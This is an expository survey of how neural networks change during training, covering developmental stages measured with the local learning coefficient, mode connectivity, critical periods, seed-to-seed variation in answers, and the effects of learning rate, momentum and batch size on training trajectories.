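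When μ is zero, the faster strategy wins permanently. This suggested an experiment in which whatever makes in-context learning slightly worse than the hybrid is removed. Singh and colleagues guessed that it was the need to match two different images of the same character, so they made the matching images identical. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, although it had not faded completely in the ordinary run there either. The model leaves out most of the network, but it deserves more confidence than one that only fits existing curves, because it led to a successful new experiment.

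In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues mathematically analyse a simplified model that chooses between a predictor based on the context and one based on the weights. They identify properties of the data that make in-context learning appear and later disappear.

### Stages and the local learning coefficient

In each of these cases, researchers already knew which structure to follow. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to find the important periods of training without that knowledge. They use a general measure of the loss around the current weights to divide a run into stages, then look for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many sets of weights fit the data equally well.

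The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly good alternatives run out as the standard gets stricter. Take a point w* where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c and m are constants. In the simplest cases m is 1, and only the power of ε remains. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The loss is then said to be degenerate at w*.

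Two losses with a single weight illustrate this. If the loss is w², it stays below ε for weights between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). If it is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The coefficients are therefore 1/2 and 1/4:

| Tolerated loss ε | Width of the range for w² | Width of the range for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The coefficient differs from sharpness. In the two-weight network, the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), but λ is 1/2 at both points because the loss rises quadratically across the valley and stays constant along it. An ordinary two-dimensional bowl would have a coefficient of 1.

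Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an existing method that estimates λ by sampling. Starting from the weights w* of a checkpoint, an algorithm takes gradient steps with added random noise, so that it visits nearby weights w with a probability proportional to

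exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the loss on n training examples, β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low losses, and γ sets how strongly it is pulled back towards w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If the sampler easily finds other weights with a low loss, the estimate is low. With γ at zero, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. A Bayesian learner weighs all possible weights by how well they fit the data, and prefers the region with the smallest value of approximately

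n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while another has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50. The learner stays in the first region while there are fewer than about 8,100 examples. Beyond that, the first region's worse fit outweighs its simplicity, and the learner switches abruptly to the second.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then measured what the model was learning in each stage.

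| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | none found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before this measurably affected their attention or the model's output. During LM3 the coefficient fell, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler, although the researchers do not know how.

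They also found five stages in a second, small transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. Its coefficient fell in the third and fourth stages, as many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. The coefficient may have fallen because changes to many other weights no longer affected the output once those weights had vanished. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

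Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for structural changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and a search over many measures is likely to find some change in any long stretch of early training. The match with the induction circuit is the most convincing because others had already described that circuit and how to measure it.

### Following individual tokens through the stages

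The coefficient is a single number for the whole network. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same language model one attention head at a time. They randomly disturbed each head's weights and measured whether the disturbances that raised the overall loss also made a given token less likely. If so, that head probably helps to predict the token. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers. UMAP, a standard algorithm for drawing maps of high-dimensional data, then places tokens with similar lists close together.

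At step 900, the map was a thin band with different kinds of token mixed together. By the end of training, word beginnings, word endings, numbers and brackets occupied separate regions. Tokens that continued a repeated pattern moved apart from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The map also showed a group that nobody had been looking for, which Wang and colleagues connect to a mechanism for counting spaces and line breaks. The overall layout was similar across four seeds. Because UMAP can distort distances, Wang and colleagues rely only on large-scale features that also appear in the original numbers.

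Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, apply the theory to training examples. Most methods of data attribution give each example one fixed influence on a prediction. If training has stages, the influence should change between them. Suppose a Bayesian learner is moving from one solution to another, and let p be the weight it still gives to the old one. The transition then adds a term to the link between examples i and j:

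p(1 − p) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in their losses between the two solutions. This term is largest at p = ½, in the middle of the transition, and for the examples on which the solutions disagree most.

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network on the properties of living things. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While the network was learning what animals have in common, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", but once it had to separate mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. In another test, they removed an example only for short periods, and this did the most damage when the example was missing during the period in which its estimated influence peaked.

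Lee and colleagues also report that in language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters changes suddenly around known transitions. The retraining tests are stronger evidence because they compare what the network learned with and without the example. They also show that the question of which examples caused a behaviour may have no single answer for a whole run.

### Phases in other models

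Stages seen in one small transformer might not occur in language models generally. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The comparison covered transformers, two designs without standard attention heads (Mamba and RWKV), and two training datasets.

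At each checkpoint, the models' word probabilities were compared with those of simple statistical rules. One rule uses only the word's overall frequency, another uses the word before it, and others use up to four preceding words. In every kind of model, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then three-word statistics and so on, moving away from the simpler rules at each step. These rules and a measure of how closely a word's meaning fits its context together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

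Michaelov and colleagues also trained all three architectures on identical data in the same order. From step 80 on, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. However, this part of the study ended after about 2 billion tokens, before the point where induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models.

The order of the phases resembles the first two stages in Hoogland and colleagues' model. The same order also appears in models without standard attention heads, so it probably comes more from the statistics of text than from any particular circuit. Short patterns recur more often than long ones, which gives a model more chances to learn them. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't show that two models contain the same mechanism.

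### How far the theory applies

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner that assigns probabilities to all possible weights and updates them as data accumulates. Gradient descent instead follows a single path that depends on the learning rate and the starting weights. The theory's learning coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training, and large networks may not reach a point where the gradient is zero even by the end.

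Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is not yet understood. They cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions and the estimated coefficient changed at the same moments. Lee and colleagues reply that the Bayesian learner is an idealisation that gives them predictions to test on networks trained in the ordinary way. This is a fair defence of the method, and one such prediction held in their retraining experiments. But it does not explain why gradient descent should behave like the idealisation, or when it will stop doing so. Even within the theory, the standard examples describe a rising coefficient, so the stages in which it falls are not yet fully explained.

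The estimates also depend on the sampling settings. For the loss w², the formula gives 1/2 when γ is zero but only 1/4 when γ is 2nβ, because γ then holds the sampler closer to w*. With γ still at 2nβ, the loss 10w² gives about 0.45, although its true coefficient is also 1/2. A change in curvature can therefore look like a change in degeneracy.

Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training when γ was large enough, and that earlier tests on trained networks recovered known values. Stability alone wouldn't rule out the error in this example, since a strong pull makes that error worse. Better evidence comes from their straight-line task, where measures based on the Hessian did not show the clear boundaries that the coefficient did, so the coefficient was not simply tracking curvature. The exact positions of the boundaries are somewhat uncertain, because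 Wang and colleagues, who used the same language model, put the ends of LM3 and LM4 at steps 9,000 and 17,500, each 500 steps later than Hoogland and colleagues did.

A boundary shows that something about the loss changed, but researchers still have to find the mechanism behind the change. Hoogland and colleagues accept this and call for experiments that test for a causal connection. Their approach does not require a finished network to take apart, which is an advantage over the progress measures for grokking. Clamping, which Singh and colleagues used on induction heads, is one way to test for a causal connection once researchers have located a stage.

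When the training data is artificial, theory can sometimes predict the stages of training and explain what they mean. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to complete sentences from an invented grammar with three levels of rules. The loss fell in steps, and its value at each plateau matched one calculated from the grammar. With each step, the model formed an internal representation of another hidden part of the sentence's structure. Early in training, only the first few layers were useful. Later, the middle layers represented the most abstract structure and the last ones refined the prediction. The calculation does not predict how long each plateau lasts, because Parley leaves open how much data each stage needs.

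## How far early training fixes the outcome

When a penalty suppressed BERT's grammatical attention heads for long enough early in training, they never formed in their usual way. So early events can have lasting effects, but how much they matter depends on whether the outcome is the final weights, the network's answers to individual questions, or its average performance. Evidence that early events change one of these doesn't show that they change the others.

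At a learning rate of 0.4, the two-weight network's runs from (2, 0) and (3, 0) end at (1.83, 0.55) and (−0.93, −1.07). The weights are very different, but both networks return every input unchanged. Individual answers can also differ when the average score is the same. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, two language models each got 112 of 200 questions right but gave different answers to 28 questions, with each model right on 14 that the other got wrong.

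### Where the weights end up

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed a test for when a run's destination becomes settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights:

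w(α) = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is below two percentage points, they count the copies as having reached the same low-loss region.

In the two-weight network, the loss is practically zero at both end points above but 0.62 at their midpoint, (0.45, −0.26). This barrier means that the runs ended in separate regions, even though the two networks behave identically.

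When Frankle and colleagues split the copies at the first step, every network except the smallest had a high barrier, with errors along the line as bad as guessing. With later splits the barrier disappeared:

| Network | Dataset | Split after which the barrier is gone | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the first step | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
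| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that split later also have fewer steps in which to drift apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues restarted the schedule after the split and trained the copies for the full number of steps. This made no difference for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. A falling learning rate can't explain the change in these two networks either, because the rate was first cut at step 32,000, after the change.

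Different data orders keep pushing two copies of a network apart for the whole run. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single small change is enough to separate them. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order, but changed the weights of one by about 10⁻⁷ at a single step. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a change in the first 2,500 steps led to a barrier between the copies and to frequently different predictions on test images. Later changes had far less effect. Zhou and colleagues call the early phase chaotic because tiny differences grow into large ones.

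They also measured how a training step on one image affects the outputs for other images. This effect changed rapidly early in training and stayed within a narrow range afterwards. But the later phase still mattered. When they replaced the network with a linear approximation of itself partway through training, test accuracy was generally lower the earlier they made the switch.

The two studies agree that there is an early sensitive phase but disagree on how long it lasts. For VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues put its end at step 1,000, while Zhou and colleagues put it at about step 2,500. For ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues put it at step 2,000, while Zhou and colleagues put it between steps 100 and 500. The studies used different disturbances and measures, so none of these numbers is a fixed property of an architecture. Both studies cover only image classifiers.

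Researchers therefore need to know what happened in the sensitive phase to explain why a run ended in a particular region. That explanation may not matter much in practice, because the accuracy of Frankle and colleagues' standard ResNet-20 and VGG-16 varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across three sets of starting weights.

Pruned networks are an exception. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from an earlier step and retrained the network. When they reset the weights to the first step, ResNet-20 lost 3.2 points of accuracy and VGG-16 lost 2.8. Both recovered their full accuracy when the reset was to a slightly later step, late enough that copies of the pruned network trained separately from there ended up in the same region.

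### Which answers the network gives

Separate regions sometimes correspond to different behaviour. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared many copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a new task, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). Every run started from the same BERT weights, and the seed determined only the data order and the starting weights of a small new output layer.

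For one task, they used models that McCoy and colleagues had already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words gets the second case wrong.

The models fell into two clusters, with high barriers between them and low barriers within each. Models in the smaller cluster tended to rely on shared words. Those in the larger cluster did better when shared words were misleading, but often used a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any complete phrase it contains. A model's cluster predicted its reliance on shared words much better than the sharpness of the loss did.

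A barrier can separate two versions of the same function, as in the two-weight network. In larger networks, this can happen when two networks have the same neurons in a different order. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would remove the barriers they had found, but did not find one. This result and the differences in behaviour make it likely that the clusters contain different solutions.

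Saphra discusses intermediate checkpoints of these classifiers in her essay for The Gradient. The checkpoints came from a second task, recognising paraphrases, and the models that switched to the better cluster were near the boundary. So the final strategy was settled before the end of training in some runs but not in others. Juneja and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to predict a model's shortcut early in fine-tuning, but they did not test this. A third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, produced very few models outside the main cluster.

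### A tiny change in the middle of a run

Changing the seed alters a run from its first step. Liu and colleagues instead studied the effect of one small change made later in training. Their paired runs differed only by a tiny change to the weights, to m or to v at one checkpoint, so any later difference had to come from how training amplified that change. In a pilot experiment with another optimiser, two unaltered copies stayed identical.

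The effect on their 77-million-parameter language model depended heavily on the step. They trained the model for 5,000 steps and compared a change to the weights at step 2,000 with one at step 4,000:

| | Changed at step 2,000 | Changed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two runs' updates after 200 steps | 96% | 4% |
| Most likely next token differs after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
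| Generated texts still identical after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers still identical after 1,000 steps | 87% | 99% |

The copies reached the 35.7% disagreement on top predictions mentioned earlier only 200 steps after the change at step 2,000. By then they also differed on 16.2% of benchmark answers, and only 0.8% of their generated texts were identical. Their average losses never differed by more than 0.06.

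When two tokens are nearly tied, a model's top prediction can change with little effect on the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.41 and another token 0.40. If the two values swap, the top prediction changes, but the loss on that token rises by only 0.025. Swaps in the opposite direction elsewhere in the text cancel that increase. Generated text is more sensitive to these swaps because one different token changes the context for every token after it.

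Changing the optimiser's moment estimates, m or v, had the most effect at the same steps as changing the weights, so a checkpoint without optimiser state doesn't show how sensitive the run is at that step.

The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained for a further 2,000 steps. On average, their changes altered 2.3% of its top predictions after 200 steps and about 1% of its benchmark answers, although about a third of its generated texts differed. The comparison can't show whether the model's larger size made it more stable, because the highest learning rate in this experiment was a fortieth of the small model's and OLMo-1B had already finished its original training.

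### Sensitivity follows the learning rate

Liu and colleagues chose which checkpoints to compare using a sensitivity score, which estimates how much an Adam step would enlarge a tiny random change in the weights. In an appendix, they report how well this score and some simpler measurements track the difference between updates after 200 steps, over ten checkpoints from one run:

| Measured at the checkpoint | Correlation with the later difference |
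|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.98 |
| Size of the update | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity score | 0.64 |
| Estimate of curvature | 0.22 |
| Length of the gradient | −0.23 |

The learning rate, which the experimenters set themselves, did far better than the score. The same pattern appears across their three seeds. The learning rates in this table follow from the published schedule, which rises for 1,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak:

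| Seed and step | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Difference between updates after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2, step 1,500 | 97% | 96% |
| Seed 1, step 2,000 | 87% | 96% |
| Seed 3, step 3,500 | 38% | 24% |
| Seed 1, step 4,000 | 23% | 4% |
| Seeds 2 and 3, step 5,000 | 10% | 2% |

Liu and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step and almost the same learning rate. At the checkpoint with the higher score, the updates typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points more and the predictions disagreed slightly less. When they forecast the results for a new seed, adding the score to simpler measurements improved some forecasts and worsened others.

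They also tested damping the updates during the periods with the highest scores as a remedy. This cut disagreement on top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83%, but raised the final loss by 0.11. Damping the updates where the gradient was largest worked about equally well on this measure (0.76%), although fewer generated texts stayed identical.

The experiment is good evidence that a tiny change can alter many predictions without affecting the average loss. It is weaker evidence for special windows in training, because a high learning rate accounts for most of the sensitivity, and training was still sensitive at step 2,000, 40% of the way through the run. But the learning rate doesn't determine which predictions will change, so researchers still have to follow the individual run to find out.

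### Lasting damage from early data

A large enough disturbance early in training can also lower average performance. Kittens that cannot use one eye early in life may never see normally with it, and biologists call this window a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again to remove fine detail. They trained the network on these blurred images for a while, then on the sharp ones for 160 epochs.

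If the training images were blurred for more than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with up to three times the error of one trained only on sharp images. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was normally improving fast, and little or none late in training.

The kind of disturbance also mattered. Networks soon recovered from training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on blurred images learns to classify them without using fine detail.

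Researchers measured how much a network depends on each layer by testing how strongly its output responds to small changes in that layer's weights. A network trained on sharp images depended most on its middle layers. Training on blurred images shifted this dependence to the last layers. The network could reverse the shift if the blur ended early in training, but not if it ended late.

The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate and with Adam, so a falling learning rate does not explain it. Stronger weight decay made the period longer and less sharply defined, and additional layers made the damage worse. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, where it depends on the depth of the network and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a systematic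 way to identify the epoch when the period occurs, which it says earlier work lacked.

Because Achille and colleagues altered the training data, their results are strong evidence that early training can reduce final accuracy. But training on blurred images for dozens of epochs is a far bigger disturbance than an unlucky data order. Shorter disturbances can have no lasting effect. For example, Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50 recovered from four epochs of a strong selectivity penalty.

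### Detours on the way to convergence

Chance can also affect how long a network takes to generalise. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained the network that adds numbers modulo 113 with 40 random seeds. Some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others.

To find out where the runs diverged, they calculated 14 summary statistics at each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts the checkpoints into a few states and estimates how often each state follows another. They call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it converge later.

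The fastest runs went straight from the first state to the one in which they generalised, while others took one or two detours. The routes split soon after the networks had memorised their training data. The overall size of the weights then fell by a moderate amount in the fast runs, and by either less or more than that in the slow ones.

The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in convergence time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the calculation uses the complete run, and a run that converges late necessarily spends more of its time in the states before convergence.

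Hu and colleagues' experiments with the network design are more informative because they show that engineers can change how much a run depends on chance, even for the same task, through the architecture and settings. When the researchers added normalisation layers to the addition network and used smaller batches, it converged about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared. An ordinary ResNet18 image classifier had no detours, but after they removed its normalisation layers and the connections that let signals skip layers, its runs split into two groups. The fast group took about 3,500 steps on average to reach the target accuracy, and the slow group took about 7,300.

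### Fifty runs of the same models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much chance matters in language models that nobody has deliberately disturbed. They took five sizes of the public model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each with nine new seeds. With the originals, this gave 50 runs that differed within each size only in their starting weights and in how the data was divided into batches.

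Average accuracy was largely the same across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, which the researchers defined as more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both trained 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs with loss spikes.

Individual answers varied much more. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

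On two sets of science questions, models trained from different seeds ended with a κ of about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. By that estimate, two models that differ only in seed give different answers to more than a third of the questions, although their average scores are nearly equal.

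The answers also settled late. At step 10,000 of 143,000, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers at a κ of only about 0.5, which was no better than the agreement between finished models with different seeds. Early training might still have determined the final answers without the effect being visible yet. To test this, researchers would have to train separate copies from the same checkpoint, as Frankle and colleagues did.

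van der Wal and colleagues also applied Hu and colleagues' method to the 50 runs. The two unusual runs left the normal sequence of states long before their scores dropped, but this was clear only in hindsight. When the researchers tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

The training path therefore explains little about average performance in these models, except in the two runs with spikes. It explains more about individual answers. This may not hold for much larger models, which the study did not include.

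### Many networks on one path

Runs can look alike in their predictions even when their weights have little in common. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. These differed in architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, treatment of the images and seed. The researchers saved about 70 checkpoints per run, which gave 151,407 networks to compare. They defined the distance between two networks as

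d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ꜀ √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the networks give to class c for image n, and N is the number of images. The distance is zero if all the predictions are identical.

With 50,000 training images and ten classes, a network's predictions are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. A map with only three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between the networks, and one with 50 dimensions captured 98%. Architecture had the most effect on a network's path through this space, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Different starting weights led to very similar paths. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster.

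Some bad starts had little effect on the path. Networks that had first learned random labels quickly joined the same path once they trained on the correct ones. This need not conflict with critical periods, because a network can recover completely on its training data and still generalise worse. Mao and colleagues observed the recovery on training images, whereas Achille and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen ones. On test images, Mao and colleagues' networks differed more, and three dimensions captured 63% of the pattern.

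Some of the similarity is unavoidable, because every network starts with roughly equal probabilities for all classes and every successful one ends close to the correct labels on the training images. Surprisingly, the paths also stay close in between. A map of the large-scale pattern may not show disagreements on individual images, similar to the disagreements that Liu and colleagues found in language models.

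*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that the low dimension comes from the task and not from any lack of flexibility in the networks. If that is right, the data explains much of the order in which a network's predictions improve, and the details of its weights explain less than one might expect. The speed of training and the occasional departures from the shared path still need an explanation, as do training failures, because Mao and colleagues excluded networks whose training had broken down numerically.

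### Generalisation without gradient descent

Researchers can even find networks that generalise well without training them. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues used a method called Guess and Check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (2026) pursues the same idea, claiming that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

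Guess and Check is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network had a 50% chance of getting each yes-or-no example right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws, and each additional example would double that number.

In their paper's title, Chiang and colleagues attribute generalisation to the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights. *Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes this, because their result holds when the loss function is changed but not when the architecture lacks the usual preference for simple functions. In common architectures, random weights tend to produce simple functions, which often generalise if they fit the data. Networks that fit the training data but generalise badly also exist, and although random draws rarely find them, gradient descent could still reach them.

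*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that gradient descent generalises better than Guess and Check in some cases of matrix factorisation, where a network represents a table of numbers as a product of several smaller or simpler ones. Guess and Check generalises worse as the network gets wider, while gradient descent continues to do well. Guess and Check improves as the network gets deeper.

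These results weaken the argument that networks generalise because of the path gradient descent takes, especially for deep, narrow networks. They don't affect explanations of why training converges or fails. A network drawn at random has no earlier steps, so it can't overshoot a valley or take too large a step because of a stale v.

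## What hyperparameters do to a trajectory

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate tracked the effect of a tiny change as well as anything else they measured. Changing the learning rate can alter a run in three ways. The network may follow the same path at a different speed, follow it with more or less jitter (random movement around the path), or take a different path and become a different network. All three affect the loss curve, so the curve alone rarely shows which one has happened.

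### Speed

On a quadratic loss with curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηS. When ηS is small, this is close to e^(−ηS), so the remaining error depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates. In the table, the learning rates add up to 1 in every row, and the errors are multiples of the starting error:

| Learning rate | Steps | Error left if S = 1 | Error left if S = 25 |
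|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.368 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.366 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 | 58 |

With S = 1, the runs reach nearly the same point, although one takes a hundred times as many steps as another. With S = 25, a learning rate of 0.1 is above the stability limit of 0.08, and the run diverges.

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) study losses shaped like a valley with a gently winding floor. They prove that when gradient descent takes small steps, its progress along the floor depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. Researchers who compare runs with different learning rates should therefore compare them when these sums are equal, rather than after the same number of steps. Otherwise a slow run can look stuck, as Saxe and colleagues' linear networks do on their plateaus.

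Momentum can also change the speed, depending on how the code defines it. Some optimisers add up past gradients, so with β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, each step becomes ten times longer. Others, including Adam, average past gradients, which leaves the length of a steady step unchanged. For this averaging form, *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves that momentum adds little speed along a flat, slowly turning valley floor. It helps mainly by raising the largest usable learning rate, by about the same factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) as in Adam's stability limit. The paper reports a matching relationship for a language model trained on short stories using mini-batch gradient descent with momentum, and a similar trend with Adam.

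### Jitter

Mini-batch gradients are noisy, so the weights never settle completely at a constant learning rate. The quadratic loss ½Sw² shows how much this costs. Suppose each gradient is the true slope, Sw, plus random noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ². Then

w(t+1) = (1 − ηS)w(t) − ηξ(t)

The noise is independent of the current weight, so the average of w², written V, obeys

V(t+1) = (1 − ηS)²V(t) + η²σ²

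The first term shrinks the jitter and the second adds to it. They balance when

V = η²σ² / (1 − (1 − ηS)²) = ησ² / (S(2 − ηS))

The average loss is ½SV, which gives

steady loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηS))

With S = σ² = 1, the steady loss is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. The average position is the minimum, w = 0, in both cases. Cutting the learning rate lowers the loss about tenfold only because w fluctuates less around the minimum, though an observer could mistake the drop for the network suddenly learning something.

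If ηS is small, the steady loss is about ησ²/4, whatever the curvature. The loss grows without bound as ηS approaches the stability limit. It is 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 and S = 19.

The loss also takes time to fall after a learning rate cut. The excess jitter shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηS)² per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, it halves about every 34 steps if S = 1, but only about every 3,500 steps if S = 0.01. Setting the learning rate straight to zero would not lower the loss, because the weights would stay where the last noisy step left them.

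### Batch size

Under the linear scaling rule, the learning rate grows by the same factor k as the batch size. The larger batch has 1/k of the noise variance, so ησ² stays the same, and so does the jitter as long as ηS is small. Each step is k times longer and uses k times as many examples, so progress per example also stays the same.

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) explain the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size is multiplied by k. They compare k small steps with one large step on the same examples. The two have nearly the same effect on the weights if the gradient hardly changes during the small steps. Using the rule, they raised the batch size of an ImageNet classifier from 256 to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy. With 256 processors instead of 8, training took one hour instead of 29.

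The assumption fails early in training, when the gradient changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, a practice called warmup. The rule also failed beyond about 8,000 images per batch, where accuracy dropped rapidly. One possible reason is that the denominator of the steady-loss formula contains ηS but not the noise, so a large enough learning rate makes training unstable however little noise the gradient has.

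Adam needs a smaller adjustment because it divides each step by √v. When noise is much larger than the true gradient, √v is roughly the size of the noise. A batch four times as large halves the noise, so η/√v doubles without any change in η. Doubling η as well gives the fourfold increase that the linear rule requires. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, prove that runs adjusted by this square-root rule all approximate the same continuous random process.

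Under the square-root rule, the summed learning rate no longer measures progress. The run with batches four times as large takes a quarter as many steps at twice the learning rate, so its sum is half as large at the same point on the path. Malladi and colleagues show that the sum of squared learning rates is the correct measure of progress for these runs. They also show, for a simple loss, that no such continuous process exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

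Experiments haven't established a single rule for how the best learning rate changes with batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56, slightly faster than a square root. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes an analysis of Adam in which the best learning rate starts to fall once the batch size passes a certain noise level.

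Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) made the widest comparison of rules for adjusting learning rates and weight decay as batch size changes. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, they tested 216 rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, using Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other weights. The best overall rule for the image classifier was to raise the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and leave weight decay unchanged. For the language model, it was to leave the learning rates unchanged and raise the matrices' weight decay in proportion to the batch size. Square-root scaling still worked best for the language model at batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but not at one or two million.

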